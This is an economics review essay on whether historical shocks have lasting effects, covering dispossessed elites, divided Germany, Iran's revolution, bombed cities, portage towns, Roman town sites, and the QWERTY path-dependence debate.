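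The result is similar in Kyrgyzstan, which went through Soviet rule. *Economic persistence despite adverse policies* reports that the income and assets of Kyrgyz households in the 2010s are strongly correlated with the average wealth of their tribes in the early twentieth century, even among households in the same locality.

A much older Chinese example is the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Shiue and Keller (2025) found in *People versus Places* that elite families kept their status under the new regime, while the areas that suffered the most destruction remained worse off. Families exposed to more destruction seem to have turned towards civil service careers, for which recruitment was by examination, and to have taught their children to do the same. Families can change occupation or move away, which may be why they recover when their home districts do not.

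### Slaveholding families after emancipation

After the Confederacy's defeat, the American South's elite lost their wealth in enslaved people but kept most of their other property. Enslaved people made up about half of the region's measured wealth in 1860, although only 21 percent of white households owned any. Emancipation eliminated this wealth, and slaveholders received no compensation except in the District of Columbia. But most of them kept their land, because proposals to divide the large estates among the people they had enslaved had failed by 1866.

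Nearly everyone in the South became poorer during the war, so a fall in slaveholders' wealth could have had causes other than emancipation. To isolate the effect of emancipation, *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) compares white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Among households whose number of slaves could be found in the 1860 census, those that had owned 4 to 17 people had about 10 percent less wealth in 1870 than those that had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned one. For owners of 18 or more, the gap was about 20 percent.

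For a larger sample, they used surnames as a guide to slaveholding. In a given county, a family called Barksdale might be much more likely to own slaves than one called Bentley. Near the top of the wealth distribution, households with slaveholding surnames had about 15 percent less wealth in 1870 than households with other surnames that had been equally rich. This gap understates slaveholders' losses, because they estimate that only 80 percent of the first group owned slaves, while 40 percent of the second group did. Since a 40 percentage point difference in slaveholding went with a 15 percent difference in wealth, the estimates imply that slaveholders lost about 38 percent (15 / 0.40) relative to households without slaves that had been equally rich.

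The sons in the surname comparison were not behind their counterparts, even though about half of all wealth around 1900 was inherited, which would imply a gap of 5 to 8 percent. Sons from the richest tenth of families were, if anything, 5 to 15 percent ahead. By 1940 the grandsons of likely slaveholders were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than their counterparts to have attended high school and somewhat more likely to have white-collar jobs, but they did not earn higher wages. The published article, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), concludes more cautiously that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had converged with their counterparts. Its abstract no longer mentions overtaking.

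The sons' wealth is measured less directly than their fathers' because the 1900 census did not record wealth. Ager and colleagues instead estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived. This method cannot distinguish a planter deep in debt from a neighbouring planter with no debt. But it did detect the fathers' losses when they applied it to the 1870 data, so it probably would not have missed a large loss among the sons.

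Ager and colleagues think connections to other elite families most likely explain the recovery. Skill in running a plantation seems less important, because sons in urban counties recovered too. Their fathers' wealth had fallen by up to 35 percent relative to that of families that often owned shops or factories and were presumably just as enterprising. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, from families that had lost less than their own. But the census does not identify the wives' parents, so Ager and colleagues inferred the fathers-in-law's wealth from the wives' first names, ages and states of birth. Studies of southern industry give conflicting evidence. One found that planters and other landed families supplied more than 60 percent of mill owners in North Carolina's textile industry, while a 1921 study of 254 southern industrialists traced about 80 percent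 of new wealth to families that had not owned slaves.

Wealth gained by luck also seems to have had little effect on the next generation. Ager and colleagues cite Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie's finding that winners of Georgia's 1832 land lottery did not pass their gains on to their descendants. But a study of the British Cape Colony found that when slaveholders received less compensation for emancipation, their sons died younger.

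All of this concerns the ranking of families within the South. Southerners who were wealthy in 1860 had at least 50 percent less wealth in 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich, whether or not they had owned slaves. Their sons still had about a quarter of that loss in 1900, and their grandsons about a tenth in 1940. If these figures are comparable, the loss halved about every 15 years until 1900 and every 30 years after that. Ager and colleagues attribute the South's long poverty mainly to weak agricultural productivity and slow industrialisation. As after the fall of the Ming, the leading families recovered their position while their region continued to lag behind.

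### East and West Germans

Germany's division after the Second World War let researchers study attitudes in much the same way. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used a survey conducted in 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide financial security in situations such as unemployment, illness and old age. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after adjustments for income and other economic interests. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

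The gap narrowed from the first survey to the second, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close in about 20 to 40 years. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and the rest came from people changing their minds.

The forecast depends on how the gap shrinks after the second survey. If a gap shrinks by an eighth in five years and keeps losing the same amount every five years, it will be gone 40 years after the first survey. If it instead loses an eighth of what remains every five years, about a third of the original gap will be left by then.

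A larger problem is that communism may not have caused the gap. A divided country works as an experiment only if its two parts were alike before the division, just as Dell's comparison in Peru required similar districts on both sides of the mita boundary. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that before the war the future East already had a larger working class, more women in paid work and lower church attendance than the future West. The war and the occupying powers then affected the two sides differently, and about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

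Migration on that scale can create a difference in attitudes even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 percent of easterners favour a large role for the state, but only 40 percent of those who leave do. If a fifth of the population leaves, support among those who remain rises to (60 − 0.2 × 40) / 0.8, or 65 percent. The division of the country would still have caused this increase, but through migration rather than by making anyone more reliant on the state.

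Becker, Mergele and Woessmann's findings make it unsafe to attribute the whole gap between East and West Germany in 1990 to communism, though communism may still have had an effect. The two regions had belonged to the same country from 1871 to 1945 and still differed at the end, so reunification alone would probably not remove such old differences quickly. The part of the gap that began to close within a dozen years is more likely to be the part that communism added. If so, convergence may stop near the pre-war difference, and the forecast of full convergence would be too optimistic.

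How much earlier differences weaken a comparison between two parts of a divided country depends on the country and the outcome. Before Korea was divided, the North had most of the heavy industry, yet the South is now far richer. The North's early advantage therefore cannot explain today's income gap, and a comparison that ignores it would understate how much the two systems mattered for income.

### Iran after 1979

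The effects of Iran's 1979 revolution seem to have lasted. Garoupa and Spruk (2025), in *Revolutions as Structural Breaks*, estimated what the country's income would have been without it. They used synthetic control, which searches for a weighted average of other countries' incomes that followed the same path as Iran's before the revolution. The later path of that average stands in for an Iran without a revolution.

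The match is close up to 1975, when income per head was $8,640 in Iran and $8,629 in the constructed comparison. By the mid-2010s, Iran's income was about half that of the comparison, with a 95 percent range of 44 to 54 percent. The comparison had reached about $31,000 per head, similar to Spain or Slovenia. The gap narrowed after the economic reforms of the 1990s but widened again after 2010.

South Korea makes up 48 percent of the comparison and Japan another 30 percent, so the estimate largely assumes that Iran would otherwise have grown like two of the most successful economies of the twentieth century. This is hard to believe, because Iran's income rose by 40 percent between 1970 and 1975, when oil prices soared, yet Saudi Arabia, the obvious oil exporter to compare it with, has a weight of only 2 percent. Iran also had much higher fertility than the comparison and a life expectancy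 11 years lower. Garoupa and Spruk excluded countries that later had major armed conflicts, which makes the comparison even more favourable, since Iran might have had some other upheaval without this revolution.

The study applied the same method to countries that had no revolution to see how often such a gap would appear by chance. Until the late 1990s, fewer than 10 percent of these countries departed from their comparisons as sharply as Iran did. After that, the share was higher but still below 20 percent. The result is suggestive, but much less certain than the narrow range of 44 to 54 percent implies.

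The effects of the war with Iraq, which began in 1980, are also hard to separate from those of the revolution. Garoupa and Spruk repeated the analysis with 1981 as the break and found no comparable gap afterwards. But by then Iran's income had already collapsed and the war was under way, so this test cannot separate the two causes. In an earlier study, Mohammad Farzanegan compared Iran with a more plausible group of Middle Eastern, North African and oil-producing countries, and estimated the joint loss from the revolution and the war at about 40 percent over 1978 to 1988. A large loss in the first decade is therefore well supported, but the claim that Iran would be twice as rich today is much more speculative.

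Garoupa and Spruk also report lasting declines in judicial independence and women's access to justice, and a growing role for the state in the economy. These changes help explain why the income gap might last. However, the gap is not a persistence effect in the strict sense, because the institutions founded in 1979 were still in place at the end of the period studied.

### Rates of recovery

| Case | Soon after the break | Later |
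|---|---|---|
| Chinese elite families, income compared with other families | Little or no lead in the middle generation | 17% lead among grandchildren |
| Slaveholding families, wealth compared with equally rich Southerners | About 38% lower in 1870 | Almost full recovery among sons by 1900 |
| Wealthy Southerners compared with equally rich Northerners | At least 50% lower in 1870 | About a quarter of the loss left in 1900, a tenth in 1940 |
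| East German attitudes compared with West German | More favourable to the state in 1997 | Forecast to converge in 20 to 40 years |
| Iran's income compared with a constructed average | About 40% lower over 1978–88, using a different comparison group | About 50% lower in the mid-2010s |

A fast rate means different things in different rows. Slaveholders' sons recovered within 30 years, which shows that the effect of emancipation on their families faded while the older hierarchy among white Southerners persisted. In Germany, fast convergence would mean that the legacy of communism was weak. Attitudes there formed over 40 years of communist rule and may take about as long to disappear, whereas a family can lose its wealth in a day and regain it within a generation if it keeps its land and connections.

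Whether the new rulers stay in power and keep to their policies seems to matter more than how violent the break was. China's land reform and Cultural Revolution hurt the old elite far more than emancipation hurt slaveholders. But after Mao's death the government brought back entrance examinations, dropped the class labels and allowed private business, and the elite's grandchildren moved ahead under the same party that had dispossessed their families.

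## Why towns stay where they are

In the best-studied cases, destroyed towns grew back, even though a town cannot leave a ruined place as a family can. After the fall of the Ming and the defeat of the Confederacy, by contrast, leading families recovered while their home regions lagged behind.

Economists have two main explanations for where towns are. One is the lasting advantages of the site, such as a harbour, a navigable river or a wide plain. The other is an early start. People move to a town for the jobs, customers and suppliers already there, and their arrival attracts others, so an early lead can settle the outcome, as the first draws do in the urn model. A large port with a good harbour fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires an event that removes either the advantages of the site or those of the existing town.

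### When a town should move

A simple model in Michaels and Rauch's 2014 working paper *Resetting the Urban Network* shows which events can move a town. Each worker produces F more at the better of two sites, and T more by working in a town, wherever the town is. Suppose a town grew up at site A, and the advantage has since shifted to site B. A worker who stays in the town gains T, and one who leaves for B gains F. If F is 3 and T is 2, people leave and the town moves to B. If F is 3 and T is 5, they stay, even though each would gain 8 if the whole town moved. That town will move only if it stops functioning, so that for a while nobody gains by staying.

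| Event | Site matters more (F = 3, T = 2) | Existing town matters more (F = 3, T = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Town destroyed, its site still the best | Regrows in place | Regrows in place |
| Site loses its advantage, town survives | Moves | Stays |
| Site loses its advantage, town collapses | Moves | Moves |

A bombed town that regrows therefore fits both explanations, though a failure to recover would have been evidence against site advantages.

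### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. They destroyed almost half of the buildings in these cities, killed 300,000 people and left 40 percent of the inhabitants homeless. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80 percent of the cities escaped almost untouched, often for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Sapporo was largely out of range, for example, and American planners spared Niigata because it was a possible target for an atomic bomb.

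Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth after 1947 with its growth from 1940 to 1947, using only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings predict. The slope relating the two would be 0 if cities never regained what they lost and −1 if they regained all of it. Allowing for growth before the war, the slope was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The 1965 estimate has a 95 percent range of about −0.71 to −1.35, so bombed cities had probably made up at least seven tenths of their losses within 20 years. This is strong evidence against a third theory, in which cities grow at random and every shock permanently changes their size.

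Government aid explains little of the recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and aid accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

A more serious alternative explanation is that refugees went home because of family ties. In the average city with casualties, only about 1 percent of residents died, so most of the missing population were refugees. Davis and Weinstein reply that Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their pre-war growth trends, although the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 percent of residents in Hiroshima and 8.5 percent in Nagasaki. Survivors could have moved to nearby cities of similar size. But about four fifths of Hiroshima's residents survived the explosion itself, so returning refugees could still account for much of the recovery there.

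The bombing also left much in place besides harbours and plains. Owners still had claims to their land, streets still led to the old centre, and each family or firm could expect others to come back. In the model, the town's T has fallen from 5 to 4, which is not enough to move it even from a poor site. Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that theories of increasing returns make no single prediction about recovery.

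Davis and Weinstein's better evidence for site advantages comes from a much longer period. They compared the population density of 39 Japanese regions in 1998 with estimates going back to the Stone Age. Even the density of archaeological sites left by hunter-gatherers, before 300 BC, has a correlation of 0.53 with modern population density. For the population in 1600, the correlation is 0.76. Farming, feudalism, two centuries of near-isolation and industrialisation changed what people needed from a place, yet the crowded regions stayed largely the same. Site advantages do not explain why the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 25 percent in 1920 to 41 percent in 1998. Davis and Weinstein therefore favour a combination of the two explanations, in which site advantages determine where people concentrate and increasing returns determine how much they concentrate there.

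### Bombed districts in Vietnam

The United States dropped at least three times the tonnage of bombs in the Vietnam War that it dropped in the Second World War. About 70 percent of the bombs that fell on Vietnam hit a tenth of its districts. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) asked whether the bombing had trapped the worst-hit places in poverty by leaving them too little to save and invest. They compared 584 districts, using distance from the wartime border between North and South as an instrumental variable. Foreign powers had placed the border at the 17th parallel in 1954, and the heaviest bombing took place near it.

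Miguel and Roland estimate that average bombing, compared with none, raised the 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points (range −1.9 to +3.5), when the national rate was 41 percent. They also found almost no effect on each province's population.

The narrow range for poverty applies only to average bombing, about 32 bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre. For a district that received 300 per square kilometre, the same estimate implies anything from a 17-point fall in the poverty rate to a 33-point rise. A direct comparison is more informative about such places, though it doesn't use the instrument. Poverty in the most heavily bombed tenth of districts was 3 percentage points lower than elsewhere, with a range of about −8 to +2. There are some signs of lasting harm in the most extreme case, Quang Tri province, where only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

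*Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* (Miguel and Roland, 2023) corrected an error that had placed every district about two degrees of latitude, or some 220 kilometres, too far north. The estimates changed only modestly.

Bombed places in Vietnam had help recovering. The government invested more per person in heavily bombed provinces, at least by 1985, and up to half a million people in the North worked on repairs during the war. Much of the bombing also hit countryside with few buildings to destroy. The study is therefore better evidence that places can escape a poverty trap than that sites determine where towns grow. Comparing districts also misses any harm to the whole country, as it does with forced labour in Peru. In neighbouring Laos, according to *Apocalypse Laos* (2021), the legacy of the American "Secret War" has held back growth, and the country remains one of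 the world's poorest. Unexploded bombs can slow growth by keeping farmland out of use long after the raids have ended.

### Towns that outlived the boat trade

Richmond, Virginia, stands at the falls of the James River. Colonial tobacco growers upstream sent their crop down in light boats and traded it there, because ocean-going ships could go no further upriver. A place where travellers had to carry boats or cargo overland around an obstacle, such as these falls, is called a portage. Canals and railways made portages unnecessary during the nineteenth century, and by 1890 almost none of the region's rivers carried commercial traffic.

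Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied what happened to such places. Many lie on the fall line, where rivers in the southeastern United States drop from the uplands to the coastal plain. To avoid selecting only the successes, they counted every point where a river crosses this line as a portage, whether or not a town grew there. They then compared areas within 15 miles of a crossing with other areas in the same river basin.

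Counties near a portage were about 2.5 times as densely populated in 2000 as comparable counties. For census tracts, which are much smaller, the ratio was about 3. Bleakley and Lin found no such concentration at placebo sites further inland on the same rivers. Density today also reflects the size of the old trade. A portage with a 10 percent larger area upstream, which meant more potential customers in the boat era, has about 4 percent higher density today. In Georgia, Augusta lies below the large basin of the Savannah River and is roughly ten times the size of Louisville, which lies at the falls of the much smaller Ogeechee.

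These towns' lead in density over their surroundings was nearly 60 percent larger in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870. If the towns had depended on the site, that lead should have shrunk once the boats stopped. From about 1930 they grew at the same rate as other equally dense places.

The pattern remains after controlling for water power, another use the falls could have kept. People may also have stayed because earlier residents had built something expensive and durable. Bleakley and Lin tested ten features of the nineteenth-century towns, including railways, literacy and the mix of industries. When they controlled for any one of these, the modern gap between counties was still a factor of 2 to 2.6. Old houses do not explain the gap either, since they make up a smaller share of the housing at portages than elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that newcomers settled where others already lived,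 though some unmeasured asset could have contributed.

The land along the fall line is fairly uniform. Richmond is about as flat as its surroundings, so its residents may lose little by living there instead of 30 miles along the river. The portages show that an early start can determine which of several similar sites becomes a town, but not whether it can keep a town at a clearly worse site.

### Britain and France after Rome

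The collapse of the Western Roman Empire gives some evidence on that harder question. Rome had built similar towns in Britain and France, often along the roads its army used. In Britain, the number of occupied rooms in private buildings in 16 major towns fell by about 90 percent between the early fourth and early fifth centuries, and from about 450 to 600 there were no functioning towns. Many French towns survived under the Franks and kept their bishops and some of their trade.

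The requirements for a good town site also changed. Roads decayed and boats improved, so medieval merchants needed access to the sea, either directly or by a navigable river. If site advantages were stronger than the pull of existing towns, towns in both countries should have moved towards water. If the pull of existing towns was stronger, only British towns should have moved.

*Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2018) found that medieval towns stood on or near Roman sites more often in France than in Britain. The working paper covers 74 Roman towns in Britain and 167 in France. Between 700 and 1700, the chance of finding a later town in Britain was around 7 to 13 times as high within 5 kilometres of a Roman town as near any other point. In France it was around 20 to 40 times as high. Today 16 of the 20 largest French cities are near a Roman town, compared with 3 of the 20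 largest in Britain.

British towns also moved to better places. Medieval British towns were roughly two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to have access to the sea, while in France the share with access hardly changed. This mattered because towns with access grew almost 10 percent faster per century from 1200 to 1800, within France as well as Britain. Michaels and Rauch calculate that if all the larger French towns of 1200 had had access, their combined population in 1800 would have been 23 to 29 percent higher. This estimate is probably too high, because better-placed towns would have drawn some of their extra people from other towns.

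The comparison covers only two countries and one collapse, so some other difference between Britain and France could explain the result. But the result holds when the comparison uses only northern France, which was more like Britain. Town locations were also about equally stable in the two countries both before and after the period when Britain lost its towns, from the Iron Age to Roman times and from the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution.

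Britain, unlike Japan, lost what a town needs to keep its place. Michaels and Rauch point out that the collapse in Britain wiped out property rights, the role of towns as obvious meeting places, and any chance of a national rebuilding effort. Roman roads and walls often survived and drew some medieval towns back to the old sites. London, York and Canterbury all stood empty before people reoccupied them. But physical remains alone kept far fewer towns in place than continuous occupation did in France.

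### How many patterns were possible

Extending the same model shows how many sites could keep a town permanently. Suppose a region has one town and five possible sites, worth 10, 9, 7, 4 and 1 to each worker, and that working in the town adds another 5. A town on the site worth 7 gives each worker 12, so nobody would gain by moving alone to the best site, which is worth 10. A town on the site worth 4 gives each worker only 9, so people would gradually leave. Three of the five sites could keep the town permanently. If working in the town added only 2, two sites could, and if it added nothing, only the best site could. The number of sites that could keep a town depends on how much the sites differ in value compared with the benefit of working in a town.

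Wartime bombing allows a direct test of whether cities have more than one stable pattern, because if they do, a large enough shock should sometimes tip a city from one into another. Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, looked for such shifts in 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries and found no support for more than one stable pattern. Cities typically recovered their share of manufacturing as well as their population. Miguel and Roland, however, cite a 2007 study by Bosker and colleagues that found some signs of multiple stable patterns in the growth of German cities after the bombing.

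A null result of this kind shows that the bombs did not push Japanese cities into another pattern, but it does not rule out that another pattern was possible. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a more recent paper, uses block-level data on Hiroshima from before and after the atomic bomb. The destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years, and the measured characteristics of its location do not explain why. People may have rebuilt there because they expected everyone else to do the same, in which case a different expectation could have produced a different centre.

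This fits the long record of Japan's regions if the balance between the two forces depends on scale. Mountains and plains differ so much that few regions could have exchanged places, but neighbouring blocks in Hiroshima, or neighbouring stretches of an American river, are similar enough for an early start to determine which one grows.

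## Keyboards and other technical standards

An early start may help a technical standard much as it helped the towns on the American fall line, because a keyboard layout or tape format is worth more to each user when others use it too. It is also easier with standards than with towns to ask whether the losing option would have been better.

The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) made famous among economists. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent on a typewriter in October 1867. Its typebars, the metal strips that carried the letters, tended to jam when keys were struck in quick succession. They hit the paper from below, out of sight, so a typist could keep printing the same letter after a jam without noticing. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the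 arms maker Remington took over production and finished the layout.

QWERTY succeeded slowly. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors were building typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these had an "Ideal" keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

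David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists could use their training only on machines with the layout they had learned, and offices needed typists who knew the layout of their machines, so both learners and offices had a reason to choose the most common layout. Few employers would pay to retrain typists who could take the skill to another firm. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

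David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His evidence came from a keyboard layout that August Dvorak, an education researcher, had patented in the 1930s. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

### Arthur's model of adoption

Such a contest resembles W. Brian Arthur's model, in which the order of arrival can decide whether all buyers choose A or B. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave its general form, which reached a wide audience through *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). R-users, who prefer A, and S-users, who prefer B, are equally common and arrive in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more at that moment. If nA and nB are the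 numbers who have already chosen each technology, the values are:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-user | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

The first term is the user's own taste, and r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds. An S-user gives up B for A once

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

and an R-user gives up A for B once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR) / r.

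Suppose the preferred technology starts at 10 and the other at 5, and each earlier adopter adds 2. The threshold is then 5/2, so a lead of three is enough to win over everybody. Here is one possible run:

| Arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | R | S | S | R | R | R | S | R | R | S |
| Choice | A | B | B | A | A | A | B | A | A | A |
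| A's lead | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The ninth arrival decides the contest by putting A ahead six users to three. The tenth user prefers B, but A is now worth 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 to this user and B only 10 + 2 × 3 = 16. Every later user will also choose A. If three of the four S-users had come first, B would have led by three. A would then have been worth 10 to the next R-user and B 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, so all ten people would have ended up with B, although six of them preferred A.

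Before anyone arrives, each technology has an even chance of winning. After one adoption, the leader's chance is two thirds, and with a lead of two it is five sixths. On average, the contest ends after nine arrivals. For hydroelectric power, r and s might instead be negative, because each new dam leaves fewer good sites. A lead would then make the leader less attractive, and the early accidents would average out.

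### Was the Dvorak keyboard better?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They restated their case for general readers in the Reason magazine article *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes how they eventually found a copy of the Navy report in a Vermont farmhouse attic.

In the Navy's test, 14 typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18, who started at 29 words a minute, had further training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the Navy's report does not explain how either group was chosen, and it measured their gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hides any improvement made during those tests. Liebowitz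 and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Without it, the gain would be somewhat over 50 percent, which would remove most of Dvorak's advantage. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

In 1956 the US government published a more careful test by Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Twenty typists is a small sample, but later studies also found that retraining took about 100 hours. In a 1973 study at Western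 Electric, six typists were 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours of training on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY.

At that rate, an experienced typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing (104 / 0.026), or roughly two years of full-time work, to recover the time spent retraining. A beginner has to learn some layout anyway and would get the 2.6 percent gain without extra training. These studies are therefore strong evidence against switching, but much weaker evidence about which layout would have been better to start with. In a 1999 article reproduced by the Independent Institute, *The Economist* overlooked this difference when it reasoned that the QWERTY standard must be efficient because retraining is not worthwhile.

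There is little good evidence on beginners. Time reported that children at the University of Chicago's demonstration school learned twice as fast on Dvorak keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak himself compared these children with high-school pupils, who were a different age and took different tests. Ergonomic studies of hand and finger movements estimate the difference between the layouts at a few percent at most.

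Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the popular story that QWERTY became the standard because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won a single contest on a Remington in Cincinnati in 1888. They found newspaper reports of many such contests. McGurrin won one in New York that August with 95.8 words a minute, and in February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. They infer that other keyboards had a fair chance and could not beat QWERTY. The reports do show that QWERTY's success did not depend on one contest. But if a Caligraph typist could reach such speeds, it is hard to argue that QWERTY won because it was faster.

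### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), divide path dependence into three degrees:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. It may not matter which side of the road a country drives on, for example, as long as everyone uses the same side.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
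- In the third degree, people could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it.

Of the three kinds of path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish, only the third involves an avoidable error, and they think it is rare. They examine it using a payoff table from Arthur's 1989 article, in which all users are alike. The first user gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster with adoption and is higher than A's once more than thirty people have adopted it. If each user considers only the present payoff, everyone chooses A, and a large population ends up worse off than it would have been with B.

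Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who knew these payoffs could profit from them. The owner of B could subsidise the first users and recover the cost from later ones, much as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district. A's owner could do the same, but B creates more value once it has enough users, so its owner can afford a larger subsidy. This is a good reason to doubt that large, obvious mistakes will last. The argument is weaker when no one owns the better option, when no one can borrow against its future earnings, or when its advantages become clear only after many people have used it.

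David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular, since it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. A firm that keeps its QWERTY keyboards shows only that switching would be unprofitable for that firm, given what everyone else uses. David also argued that the burden of proof lies with those who say the market chose well, because economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win under increasing returns. His theoretical point is fair, but he had definitely claimed that the market chose the wrong keyboard, and in his reply he did not defend the Navy study on which that claim rested.

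David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, makes the stronger objection that people keep patching the results of early choices. Each repair may be worth making, so no one ever seems to be tolerating a serious mistake, yet together the repairs can cost a lot. His example is old software that could not handle the year 2000, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix. Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree of path dependence does cover avoidable past errors, but only if a better choice was feasible and people could have known then that it was better.

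Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, argues that the question is whether some other institution would have chosen the keyboard standard better, not just whether contemporaries knew of a better keyboard. No institution could have chosen Dvorak's layout in the 1890s, because it did not exist for another forty years. The realistic alternative was the Ideal keyboard, but the tests in this dispute compare QWERTY with Dvorak.

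Laboratory evidence supports the sceptics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up experimental markets in 2009 and found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product. But a skill that takes a hundred hours to replace is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory.

### A layout designed for typebars

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), the most detailed recent work, challenges the idea that QWERTY was an accident. Galbraith and Kay studied about 600 letters and other documents from Sholes and his business partner. They argue that Sholes solved the jamming problem by giving neighbouring typebars letters that rarely occur together in English. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would make neighbouring typebars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's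 layout.

These counts are persuasive evidence that the layout suited the machine. Galbraith and Kay's further claim that Sholes kept the principle as a trade secret is more speculative. The letters hardly mention the keyboard, which could mean that the partners were guarding a secret or that they were busy with other problems.

Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence. But David uses "historical accident" to mean a cause unrelated to the qualities that matter now, whether or not it was random or foolish. The need to keep typebars apart is such a cause, since it is irrelevant on a laptop. Galbraith and Kay also point out that anyone can now change a computer's layout with software, and few people do. But software removes only the cost of changing the machine, which was already low in the 1890s, and typists still have to relearn the keys.

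Their evidence does weaken the case that QWERTY won by chance. If QWERTY jammed less than its rivals on the machines that dominated the market for about twenty years, it may have gained its early lead on merit, and it might well have won again in a rerun of the 1880s.

### Video recorders and nuclear reactors

Sony's Betamax, the early leader among home video recorder formats, lost to JVC's VHS. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which allowed longer recordings. When RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, they could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. VHS outsold Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

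Liebowitz and Margolis's history shows that buyers' preferences decided the contest between VHS and Betamax, which Arthur had cited as a case where luck decided the winner, and possibly the wrong one. Reviews found no consistent difference in picture quality, and buyers in America, Europe and Japan all preferred VHS's longer tapes. In the model's terms, most buyers were the same type of user, and Sony's lead was too small to outweigh their preference. Increasing returns probably still affected how complete VHS's victory was. Betamax's world share had fallen to 12 percent by 1983, even though by the early 1980s it could record for five hours, enough for almost any film.

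Nuclear power is a better candidate for a costly early choice. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, or light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 article that this design became dominant largely because the US Navy developed it for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for commercial use, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up. A design that suits a submarine need not suit a power station, so this is a clear example of an early cause unrelated to the later purpose.

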